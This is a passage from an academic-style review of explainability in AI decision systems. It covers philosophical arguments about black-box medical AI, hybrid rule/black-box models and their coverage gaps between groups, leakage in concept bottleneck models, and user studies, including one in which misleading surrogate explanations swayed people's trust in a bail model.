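A doctor could therefore trust a system that calculates chemotherapy doses without knowing how it reached a particular dose.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box with a second algorithm only moves the problem, because someone then has to show the second algorithm is transparent. This is a good objection to a surrogate that nobody has checked. It is much weaker against a short rule list that makes the decision itself, since there is no second model to doubt, or against a small decision tree that provably matches the black box.

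Durán and Jongsma draw a narrower conclusion than London. They hold that an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its result, but is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they put safety first, and knowing the algorithm's accuracy would not settle which is right. Durán and Jongsma want doctors and patients to discuss what to do, but think they can do so without knowing how the algorithm works internally.

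Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, doubt that people can separate the two questions so neatly. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may rest on a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. If the patient and doctor cannot see that judgement, they cannot easily disagree with it. Durán and Jongsma's remedy is to have the system list several treatments with their risks so that the patient can choose. But the list would not reveal a value judgement that had already excluded a treatment.

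Véliz and colleagues also describe how a reliable system can become unreliable without anyone noticing. An algorithm correctly learns that patients from one postal area have a higher risk of severe cancer because of a toxic factory there. The factory closes, but the algorithm keeps predicting severe cancer, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have done harm. Nobody can tell from a patient's recovery that the operation was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment. A readable score might also help reveal it, since a local doctor who saw that the score added points for the postal area could ask whether those points still made sense.

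Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that their list of evidence is open to additions, such as measures of a system's uncertainty. They also say that doctors should be able to judge whether the input data are good and whether an output is reasonable. This brings them closer to their critics, because the harder a system is to understand, the harder it is for a doctor to judge whether its output is reasonable.

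### From an accurate system to a good outcome

London compares models by their accuracy, but their effect on patients depends on how doctors use them. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) turn his charge around by arguing that favouring accurate black boxes over readable models may itself be a lethal prejudice. If doctors ignore a system they do not understand, patients do not benefit from its extra accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues add that this would give designers a reason to build readable models even if doctors' preference for them were irrational. They also cite Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate.

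Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a black-box system that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it found more of the cardiac arrests than dispatchers had, and faster. But in a randomised trial in Copenhagen, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who worked without them.

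Hildt thinks the lack of explanation could have played an essential part, but no study has investigated why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts. Other possible reasons are poor training and the large number of false alarms, each of which could send an ambulance to someone who did not need it. The trial therefore supports Hatherley and colleagues' claim that accuracy is not enough, but it does not show that an explanation would have helped.

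Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, develops the argument from outcomes furthest. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter, and argues that this is still a reason to favour explanation. His first reason is that people often make poor use of accurate systems. In one experiment he cites, participants judged hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When it disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases, and their accuracy did not improve.

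In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. Explanations could address both problems by giving people reasons to accept good advice and by making bad advice easier to check.

The weak point is the evidence that explanations do this. Buijsman concedes that common methods, such as feature scores and counterfactuals, have brought little or no improvement. He replies that participants in these studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do, so the methods had not made it understandable. The failures would then be evidence against those methods, not against understanding itself. He also cites more encouraging results. In one study of reasoning puzzles, people who saw only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than people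 who also saw explanations, and kept doing so after it became less accurate. His reply is reasonable, but a hospital choosing a system today can use only the methods that exist.

Buijsman's other reason is that explanations can help people correct mistakes they discover later. Explanations can help applicants contest decisions, and engineers can repair a system more precisely if they know why it failed. A system that starts out slightly less accurate could therefore end up better. He admits that engineers have few ways to repair a neural network except by retraining it, so an explanation of the fault may not help them fix it.

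He also accepts that an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better results once all these problems are counted. The worked example shows how close such a comparison can be. Suppose a hospital can use a black box that is right 90% of the time and whose advice doctors always accept, or a readable model that is right 88% of the time. If doctors used the readable model as well as the officer used explanation A, they would make the right decision in 91.0% of cases. If they used it only as well as she used explanation B, they would be right in 88.2%. Apart from the time spent reading, L doesn't affect the choice, because it multiplies the errors on both sides equally. London and his critics therefore need to know how doctors behave with each model, because pointing out that lives are at stake can't settle their dispute.

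### Reasons owed to the person

Other philosophers would want explanations even if these did not improve any outcome. Buijsman groups several of their arguments together as procedural, meaning that they concern how an institution reaches its decisions:

- Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to the information they need to present their own interests, to find their way through systems of rules, and to have mistakes put right.
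- Bram Vaassen argues that people cannot shape their lives according to their own goals if they cannot find out how decisions about them work.
- Berman Chan argues that a doctor who respects a patient's dignity and autonomy has to be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment.
- Seth Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that democratic legitimacy requires those who hold that power to explain its use.

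Institutions can meet some of these demands without explaining individual outputs. A bank could publish what its model aims to predict, how often it is wrong, how it performs for different groups and how applicants can appeal. Buijsman thinks this would let people object to the system as a whole. This information would not help an applicant who accepts the system but thinks its decision about her was wrong.

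His own proposal is to require an explanation of the final decision instead of the model. An opaque system can then take part as long as a person can give the full reasons for the decision without mentioning it. He gives three examples:

- A system for suspected sepsis proposes further tests, and the doctors make the diagnosis from the results.
- In breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examine each image separately, and a woman has further tests if either of them flags a possible cancer.
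- An insurer's system pays the claims it scores highly, and passes all the others to an employee who assesses them without its help.

The insurance arrangement works well for the people who most want an explanation, those whose claims are rejected, because only a human employee can reject a claim, and that employee can give reasons. The screening arrangement leaves more unexplained. If a woman is called back because of the AI system, doctors can explain her eventual diagnosis but may be unable to explain the callback. Buijsman acknowledges that a false alarm at this stage can have very serious consequences. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, likewise finds a compelling case against black boxes that act alone in medicine, but not against every medical system that people cannot explain.

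### Which arguments grow with the stakes

If explanations help people catch errors, the case for them grows in proportion to the harm an error does. The case for accuracy grows at the same rate. Higher stakes therefore give a hospital more reason to pay for either explanations or accuracy, but no more reason to choose one over the other.

A different argument, about testing, does favor readable models as the stakes rise. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, holds that people can decide whether to trust a system by running it and watching what it does, much as heart patients come to rely on a pacemaker after checking their pulse. On this view, interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. But testing takes more cases when people can tolerate fewer errors. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, its users can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Three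 hundred such tests support a limit of 1 in 100, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. If an error does a hundred times as much harm, people need a hundred times as many tests to keep the expected loss the same.

Shen acknowledges that interpretability can reduce how much data people need and can help when they cannot specify in advance everything they want from a system. A reader can see what a short rule list will do with a patient unlike any in the tests, though she still has to know whether that would be right. A surrogate model helps less because it may not match the black box for such a patient.

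Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes depends on how much harm each decision could do, how many similar decisions will follow, and whether anyone can undo the first one. A bank can later approve a loan it wrongly refused, but a surgeon cannot reverse an unnecessary operation. An explanation given after the operation may protect later patients, but the first patient needed it beforehand.

Most of the procedural arguments do not depend on errors. If a bank correctly refuses someone a mortgage, the refusal may still upset her plans for years, and on Vaassen's view she has a strong claim to know how the bank reached it. Her claim grows with the importance of the decision in her life, which is different from the harm a wrong decision would do, though the two usually rise together. Lazar's argument depends on power. A company that screens applicants for most of the employers in a town has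 a great deal of power over those applicants, even if each job is minor.

The need to reveal hidden value judgements depends on how much people disagree about them. With chemotherapy, a patient may care more about avoiding pain than about living longer, so she has good reason to ask what value judgements a recommendation is based on. A cardiac arrest is at least as serious, but almost everyone wants the dispatcher to start resuscitation at once, and stopping to read an explanation could kill the patient.

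## Hybrid designs tested on data

A hybrid model provides explanations only for the cases its rules decide, and it may be less accurate than its black box alone. Researchers have measured both drawbacks on public datasets about income, employment and crime.

### Rules first, black box otherwise

In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) fix in advance which model decides each case. A computer checks the case against a set of rules for "yes", then a set for "no". The first rule that applies settles the case, and if none applies, the case goes to the black box. Training uses only the black box's outputs on past cases, so a bank could add rules to a model it has bought and cannot inspect.

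The training procedure looks for the rules that minimise

error rate + α₁ × (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ × coverage,

where coverage is the share of cases that the rules decide. Suppose α₁ is 0.001 and α₂ is 0.05. A new rule has three conditions, takes over 100 of 1,000 cases from the black box and causes one extra error. The quantity changes by 0.001 + 0.003 − 0.005 = −0.001, so the rule is worth adding. If it caused three extra errors, it would not be.

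Wang and Lin also built a version with a linear score and two cut-offs. It labels cases above the upper cut-off "yes" and cases below the lower one "no", and the black box classifies the rest.

They tested both versions on two tasks: predicting from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and predicting delinquency from a survey of children's exposure to violence. The black boxes, AdaBoost and XGBoost, each combined hundreds of small decision trees. The last column gives the best result from a rule model or small tree used alone.

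| Data and hybrid | Coverage | Hybrid accuracy | Black box alone | Best rules or tree alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, rules with AdaBoost | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| Census, linear score with AdaBoost | 39.0% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| Delinquency, rules with XGBoost | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| Delinquency, linear score with AdaBoost | 85.5% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 88.6% |

The delinquency results are the best evidence for hybrids. Two rules decided 80% of the cases with no loss of accuracy, while the models that people could read in full were about two percentage points less accurate. The census results are weaker evidence, because a decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves was as accurate as the rule hybrid and covered everyone. The hybrid's only advantage there was that its two rules were shorter.

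Accuracy fell more on two other datasets, declining steadily as the rules handled more cases. For predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, the best black box was right 77.4% of the time and the best tree 67.8%. For predicting whom New York police would frisk, the figures were 70.2% and 67.9%.

Even the covered cases may not get a useful explanation. One hybrid predicted whether readers would vote a Yelp review of a doctor "useful". It had 64.9% coverage and 60.5% accuracy, where guessing would be right about half the time. One of its rules classes a review as useful if it contains "age" and does not contain "worth". Anyone can follow this rule, but it is hard to see why those words would predict a review's usefulness.

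The coverage figure also doesn't show which outcomes come with explanations. Both rules in the census hybrid predict an income below $50,000, so every prediction of a higher income comes from AdaBoost. A lender that used this hybrid to approve high earners could never explain an approval, or a refusal if the rules predicted only higher incomes instead.

Wang and Lin suggest using a post-hoc method to explain the cases that go to the black box. This brings back the problems of surrogate models and probably makes them worse, because simple rules could not settle these cases.

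### Letting the user choose

In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) pair a black box with a companion rule list and let the user choose between them for each case. The list shows which rule applies, how accurate that rule is and how accurate the black box is on the same kind of case. A loan officer can then take the rule's answer and its reason, or the black box's unexplained answer.

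The designers do not know how often users will choose the rules, so they train the list to do well at every level of coverage. If the first m rules cover a share T(m) of cases, and A(m) is the accuracy of the whole system when those rules replace the black box, training maximises

½ Σ [A(m) + A(m − 1)] × [T(m) − T(m − 1)] − α × (number of rules).

The sum is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. On eight datasets, Pan and colleagues compared their lists with two kinds of rule list trained without using the black box. With a random forest as the black box, the companion lists had a larger area than the better rival on seven datasets, but by only 0.004 to 0.011.

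Their list for the delinquency data shows how the cost of a readable answer varies. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Rule | Share of cases | Rule accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Coverage so far | Overall accuracy lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 83.7% | 0 points |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 90.3% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 97.1% | 0.6 points |
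| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 99.7% | 1.1 points |

Using all four rules lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the first rule covers most children and is as accurate as the black box. But a child covered by the fourth rule would get a readable prediction that is little better than a coin toss, whereas the black box is right 71.4% of the time. Reporting both accuracies for each rule reveals this difference, which the overall average hides.

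Users seem willing to give up some accuracy, but they differ widely in how much. Pan and colleagues surveyed 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business. About 80% would choose a rule that was up to 4% less accurate, in relative terms, than the black box. At least 30% would still choose one that was 25% less accurate.

A decision remains opaque whenever the user picks the black box. At a bank, the loan officer makes that choice, so whether an applicant can get a reason depends on the officer's preference. The bank would also have to stop officers from looking at both answers and keeping the one they like better. Otherwise the rule would explain the answer but not why the officer chose it.

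### Setting the coverage in advance

With both of these methods, designers have trouble getting the coverage they want, because training relies on a partly random search. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, a designer who wanted a companion list with at least 50% coverage had to accept about 75% in half of the runs. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, address this with a method called HybridCORELS. The designer sets a minimum coverage, and the method looks for the rule list that meets it and minimises

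errors/N + λ × (number of rules) + β × (cases sent to the black box)/N,

where N is the number of training cases. With 10,000 cases and λ = 0.001, an extra rule has to remove more than ten errors to be worth adding, unless the list needs it to reach the minimum coverage. The designers set β below 1/N, so that even moving every case to the rules could not make up for one more error. This last term therefore only breaks ties, and the minimum does the real work.

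HybridCORELS builds rule lists one rule at a time from a fixed set of candidate rules. It calculates the best score that any extension of a list could reach, and drops the list if that score is worse than one already found. If the search finishes, it has proved that no better list can be built from the candidate rules.

The designer can train the two parts in either order:

- **Black box first.** The rules then take over cases where they do as well as the black box or better. They can correct its known mistakes, and the method works with a black box that already exists.
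- **Rules first.** The black box then trains with extra weight on the cases left to it. Since its errors are not yet known when the rules are chosen, the objective counts only those it could not avoid, which arise when identical records have different outcomes.

The extra weight should be moderate. In one set of tests, weighting errors on the remaining cases about 7.4 times as heavily improved the black box's accuracy on those cases in 93% of experiments, by at most 2.27 percentage points. Much heavier weights sometimes caused overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

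Ferry and colleagues compared these methods on census data from Texas, where the task was to predict whether someone had a job. These examples all use AdaBoost as the black box:

| Method | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin's rule sets | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Companion rule list | 75.8% | 73.7% |

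The differences are small, and Ferry and colleagues picked each example for its high accuracy on the test data, which probably makes all four look better than they are. The full curves are more useful. On both the employment and the income data, HybridCORELS reached about 70% coverage with the same accuracy as the black box alone. Above 85% coverage on the employment data, training the rules first gave worse results than the other methods.

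### Why there may be a best level of coverage

A hybrid can also be more accurate than its black box. Ferry and colleagues explain this with a bound on how badly a trained model can do on new cases. Suppose that some possible hybrid makes no errors at all, that the designer already knows which region of cases to give to the simple model, and that m of the N training cases fall in that region. Let B be the number of possible black boxes and S the number of possible simple models. The probability that training produces a hybrid with an error rate above ε is then at most

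B × e^(−ε(N − m)) + S × e^(−εm).

Each term is an upper bound on the chance that a bad model fits all its training cases by luck. Giving more cases to the simple model shrinks the second term and increases the first. The full bound averages over the possible values of m, with small corrections for the extremes.

For a fixed split, setting the derivative to zero gives the best coverage:

m/N = ½ − ln(B/S)/(2εN).

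If there are 10¹⁰⁰ times as many possible black boxes as simple models and ε is 5%, the best coverage is about 27% with 10,000 training cases and about 38% with 20,000. A more flexible black box needs more of the data to avoid overfitting, and a larger dataset leaves more data for the rules.

This formula is unsuitable for setting a real system's coverage. Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose, and real data rarely allow a model with no errors. Its recommended coverage never exceeds 50% when black boxes outnumber simple models, yet 70% coverage did not reduce accuracy on the employment data. Ferry and colleagues recommend trying many levels of coverage and measuring the accuracy of each.

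On COMPAS, they did find a best level in the middle. A hybrid with these three rules had 42.7% coverage and 68.1% accuracy, which was better than its random forest alone:

1. If the person has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.

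None of these rules applies to anyone under 24, so the black box decides every case in that age group.

### Where the errors end up

Suppose a bank's black box is right about 900 of 1,000 applications. The bank adds rules that decide the 600 easiest ones.

| | Cases | Black box alone: errors | Hybrid: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by rules in the hybrid | 600 | 36 (94% accuracy) | 42 (93% accuracy) |
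| Left to the black box | 400 | 64 (84% accuracy) | 64 (84% accuracy) |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (90% accuracy) | 106 (89.4% accuracy) |

The bank can now explain 60% of its decisions and has lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. But 64 of the 106 errors, or about 60%, are among the decisions it cannot explain. An applicant has a 62% chance of getting the reason for a correct decision but only a 40% chance for a wrong one. Coverage, the share of decisions that can be explained, therefore overstates how much the hybrid helps people who need to contest a decision.

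The rules may still help the bank find errors. If loan officers who read them caught six of the 42 errors without overturning any correct decisions, the hybrid would be as accurate as the black box. The bank could also have experts review the opaque part, as Ferry and colleagues suggest. They would check 400 cases instead of 1,000 and find an error in about one in six instead of one in ten.

### Unequal coverage between groups

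If the rules suit some groups better than others, people in those groups will be much more likely to get a reason. Suppose 700 of the bank's 1,000 applicants are over 30, and the rules decide 520 of their cases but only 80 of the 300 cases from younger applicants. Coverage is 74% for the older group and 27% for the younger one, although the overall figure is still 60%.

Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measure this as the highest group coverage minus the lowest, about 0.48 here. They tested four hybrid methods: Wang and Lin's rule sets, companion rule lists and both versions of HybridCORELS. They used COMPAS, the census income records and a census employment dataset with more than 200,000 people, and grouped people by age, gender and race.

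A single trained model might have an unusually large or small gap by chance, so for each method the researchers trained about 10,000 models on resampled data and studied those nearly as accurate as a reference model with similar coverage. They found substantial gaps in almost every setting. In several, the gap came close to 1, meaning nearly everyone in one group got a readable decision and almost nobody in another did. With Wang and Lin's method on COMPAS, African American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups.

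The gaps were usually largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%. This is partly arithmetic, since groups cannot differ much when the rules decide almost every case or almost none. The gaps are still a practical problem, because designers choose a hybrid to use both parts.

The same person could also get a rule from one model and the black box from another that was about equally accurate. Jabbar Zare and colleagues score this as 1 − 2|F − ½|, where F is the share of these models whose rules cover the person. Someone covered by rules in half of the models scores 1, and someone covered in 90% scores 0.2. High scores were more common at middle levels of coverage, so whether some people got a reason depended largely on which of several good models the designer picked.

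Vidal and Ferry argue that when many models predict about equally well, designers can choose among them on other grounds. Jabbar Zare and colleagues did this by changing HybridCORELS to reject any rule list whose gap on the training data exceeded a limit, usually 0.05. This made the gaps on new data much smaller, with little or no loss of accuracy and at most a few more rules. In several settings, differences between groups in the predictions also shrank. The limit did not make individual assignments less arbitrary.

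This measure counts who gets a readable decision, whether it is an approval or a refusal. Two groups could have equal coverage even if the rules mostly explained approvals in one and refusals in the other. A bank that wants applicants to be able to contest decisions should also compare the groups' coverage among refused applicants, and among those whose refusals later proved wrong.

### Routing by difficulty and routing by stakes

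These methods use the rules for cases that are easy to predict, which may not be the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The objectives of Wang and Lin, Pan and colleagues, and Ferry and colleagues weight every error equally and give the same value to each case the rules cover, whether it concerns an overdraft or a mortgage.

Suppose a bank decides on 900 overdrafts of $300 each and 100 mortgages of $300,000 each. Its rules decide 590 of the overdrafts and 10 of the mortgages, so they cover 60% of the cases but only about 10% of the money.

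Companion rule lists come closest to using a readable model when the stakes are high, because a loan officer can insist on a readable rule for every mortgage. But the lists are trained on the assumption that users accept rules in order of accuracy, so a list may have no good rule for mortgages. The insurance arrangement that Buijsman describes does take consequences into account, since only a human employee can reject a claim, but it sends the serious cases to that employee rather than to a readable model.

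Designers could adapt HybridCORELS to route cases by stakes. Its search already rejects rule lists that cover too few cases, and the version by Jabbar Zare and colleagues also rejects lists with too large a gap between groups. A bank could similarly require the rules to decide at least 90 of the 100 mortgages.

This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, because the black box was presumably assigned those mortgages for its higher accuracy on them. Suppose the rules decide 80% of the 80 mortgages they take over correctly, where the black box decided 84% correctly. They would make 16 errors instead of about 13. The change would reduce errors only if people who read the rules caught at least four of the 16 and did not overturn correct decisions. The bank might still accept more errors in order to give mortgage applicants reasons, but it would then be relying on the procedural arguments for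 explanation.

### Concept bottleneck models

Wang and Lin acknowledge that rules and linear formulas are not designed for raw images, where a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Concept bottleneck models suit such data better. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use a deep network g, called the encoder, to turn an image x into scores for named concepts. A second model f, the predictor, computes the output f(g(x)) from those scores alone.

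They tested this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird in photographs from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the models in three ways:

- **Independent:** the predictor learns from the true concepts, which people have labelled.
- **Sequential:** the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from its scores.
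- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising the error in the final prediction plus λ times the error in the concepts.

| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee data. It did on the bird data, but joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy, perhaps because the encoder could adjust its concept scores to suit the final prediction.

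Every case passes through both parts of such a model, so some opacity always remains. Nobody can follow how the encoder arrives at "bone spur", although a radiologist can check the x-ray for one. The predictor is not always readable either. Koh and colleagues used a linear formula for birds, but it has 22,400 weights, 112 for each of 200 species. For knees, they used a small neural network, so neither part of that model is interpretable.

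The concepts may also be wrong. The bird models got about 3% of them wrong, or three to four of the 112 in a typical photograph. Koh and colleagues also labelled concepts by species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow that way, even in photographs that did not show them.

A person can correct a wrong concept and see how the prediction changes. In simulations by Koh and colleagues, such corrections made the models substantially more accurate. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines the benefit of corrections as the gain in accuracy when a person may correct up to a fixed number of concepts. Finding out whether people make good use of this option requires user studies.

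### Information hidden in the concepts

Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a bank judges applicants' statements using two concepts, "stable income" and "rising debts". Of 100 applicants with stable incomes and no rising debts, 80 will repay, and the other 20 gamble heavily and will default. All 100 have the same true concept values, so the best predictor that uses only those values approves everyone and is right for 80 of them.

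During joint training, the encoder might learn to score "stable income" at 0.95 for people who do not gamble and 0.85 for those who do. The predictor could then refuse anyone below 0.90 and classify all 100 applicants correctly. A refused gambler would see a high score for stable income, a low one for rising debts, and no mention of gambling. If a loan officer corrected the income score to 1, because the applicant's income really is stable, the model would approve a loan that will default.

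*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. In the example, this is 20 percentage points. High accuracy on the concepts does not rule out leakage, since the encoder in the example correctly labels all 100 incomes as stable. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the outcome. It trains one simple predictor on the true values of these concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the outcome better, they contain information that the true values do not.

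Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor prevents this kind of leakage. In the loan example, 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1, so accuracy falls back to 80%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" models and warns that a popular alternative, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, may leak more.

Researchers disagree about whether that loss is worth accepting. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that the more a model leaks, the less people can follow its reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is often necessary because people can rarely name and label every concept that matters. On the bird data, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy than others when they had fewer concepts. He also defends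 side channels, extra unnamed inputs to the predictor. He proposes training models to still predict well when people correct all the concepts, which would reduce the danger in the loan officer's correction.

This defence is good if the concepts are meant to help experts improve predictions, but weaker if they are meant to give reasons. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when important concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But if a hard model has a short linear predictor, a reader can work out exactly how the listed concepts led to the output, even when the output is wrong. The refused gambler cannot do this with a model that has leakage, however accurate it is.

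A bank that accepts some leakage could still check individual cases for it by rounding the concept scores and rerunning the predictor. For the refused gambler, the answer would change from "refuse" to "approve", so the bank would know that the named concepts alone did not account for the refusal. When an answer changed, the bank could examine the explanation before giving it to the applicant. The change would not always mean leakage, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about a concept.

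## Experiments comparing readable models with explained black boxes

Researchers run experiments with people to find out whether they understand a readable model better than a black box and whether they make better use of its advice, because tests on datasets cannot measure either. They show participants a readable model, a bare black box or a black box with a post-hoc explanation, and compare what the participants do. The experiments that shaped this debate date from 2018 to 2022. Newer ones, from 2025 and 2026, have added detail without overturning the main findings.

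Several of these studies use a test called forward simulation, in which someone looks at a case and predicts the model's output. A loan officer who can reliably predict a model's decisions has probably learned something about how it treats applicants.

### The same model, shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula that used either two features or eight. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the apartments so that the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers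 presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured

simulation error = |m − g| and deviation = |m − e|,

where m is the model's prediction, g is the person's guess at that prediction, and e is the person's own estimate. If the model predicts $1.2 million, and someone guesses that it will predict $1.0 million and then estimates the price at $1.1 million, the simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation is $100,000.

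People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing its predictions than the other groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations. (The effect sizes for this study are calculated from its test statistics and group sizes.) But they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature version (a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations). Following it more closely would have helped them on typical apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

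The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula generally stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not:

| Experiment | People | Change to the design | How much closer they stayed when they saw the formula |
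|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. People may have kept their own price close to the model's high price because they had just worked it out. They may also have been too occupied with the formula to notice the strange layout. The fourth experiment supports the second cause, because the effect persisted when people no longer guessed the model's prediction and largely disappeared when a message pointed out the layout. However, that experiment used only the two-feature formula, which is not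 much information to take in. The formula may instead have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor space and away from the number of bedrooms, which it did not include.

A bank that uses a readable credit score could ask loan officers to write down their own view before they see the score, or it could have the software flag unusual applications. Flagging them requires a way to recognise them, and a warning that appeared too often might lose its effect.

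The readable formula did help the researchers themselves find its weakness. They designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could see how much weight the formula gave to bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor with time to study a model may therefore benefit from its readability even if the people who use it every day do not.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested again whether people follow a model more when they can read it. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. Their model added up six separate effects, and half of the participants saw a chart of each one. Before starting, 180 of the participants had to choose between the model and their own judgement. The share who chose the model was only slightly higher among those who saw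 the charts, and the difference was not statistically significant. The share rose significantly when participants were allowed to adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes.

With 180 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, so the charts may have had a smaller benefit that it missed. The result still agrees with the earlier finding that people do not follow a model much more when they can read it. Bohlen and colleagues did not plant unusual cases, so their experiment does not test the finding about large mistakes.

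### When the explanation is all people have

Someone who decides whether to adopt a black box may have little to go on except its explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far a misleading surrogate could influence that decision:

1. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted past jail terms and missed court dates.
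2. They trained a model on records of about 32,000 defendants. It used race and gender, ignored the two facts the students wanted, and was right 83% of the time.
3. They built three surrogates by searching through candidate rules. To keep a feature out, they removed every candidate rule that mentioned it. To bring a feature in, they had the search reward rules that included it.
4. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the surrogates, and asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

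The model was itself a set of readable rules, so some students could see it directly. Surrogates could match the model without using race or gender by relying on correlated features, as the employment rule did with age.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
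| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is probably one student out of eleven. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still too large to be plausibly due to chance, but one or two people could account for the gap between 70% and 88%. The students' written reasons also centred on whether race and gender appeared.

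This is good evidence that a high-fidelity surrogate can lead people to approve of a model they would reject if they could read it, but weaker evidence that readable models protect defendants. If a court used the third surrogate as its actual model, its decisions would match the original's in about 98% of cases and would follow race and gender almost as closely. Everyone could read the rules the court was really using, and most of these students would probably still approve of the model.

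Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore several surrogates of the model, including ones that showed its predictions separately by race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. The result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can ask their own questions, but six people are too few to establish this.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, studied people who could check a model's outputs for themselves. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Its answers came with no explanation, with highlights on the four words that most influenced the answer, or with highlights on four random words. Of the 327 people recruited across the nine conditions, 286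 gave usable answers.

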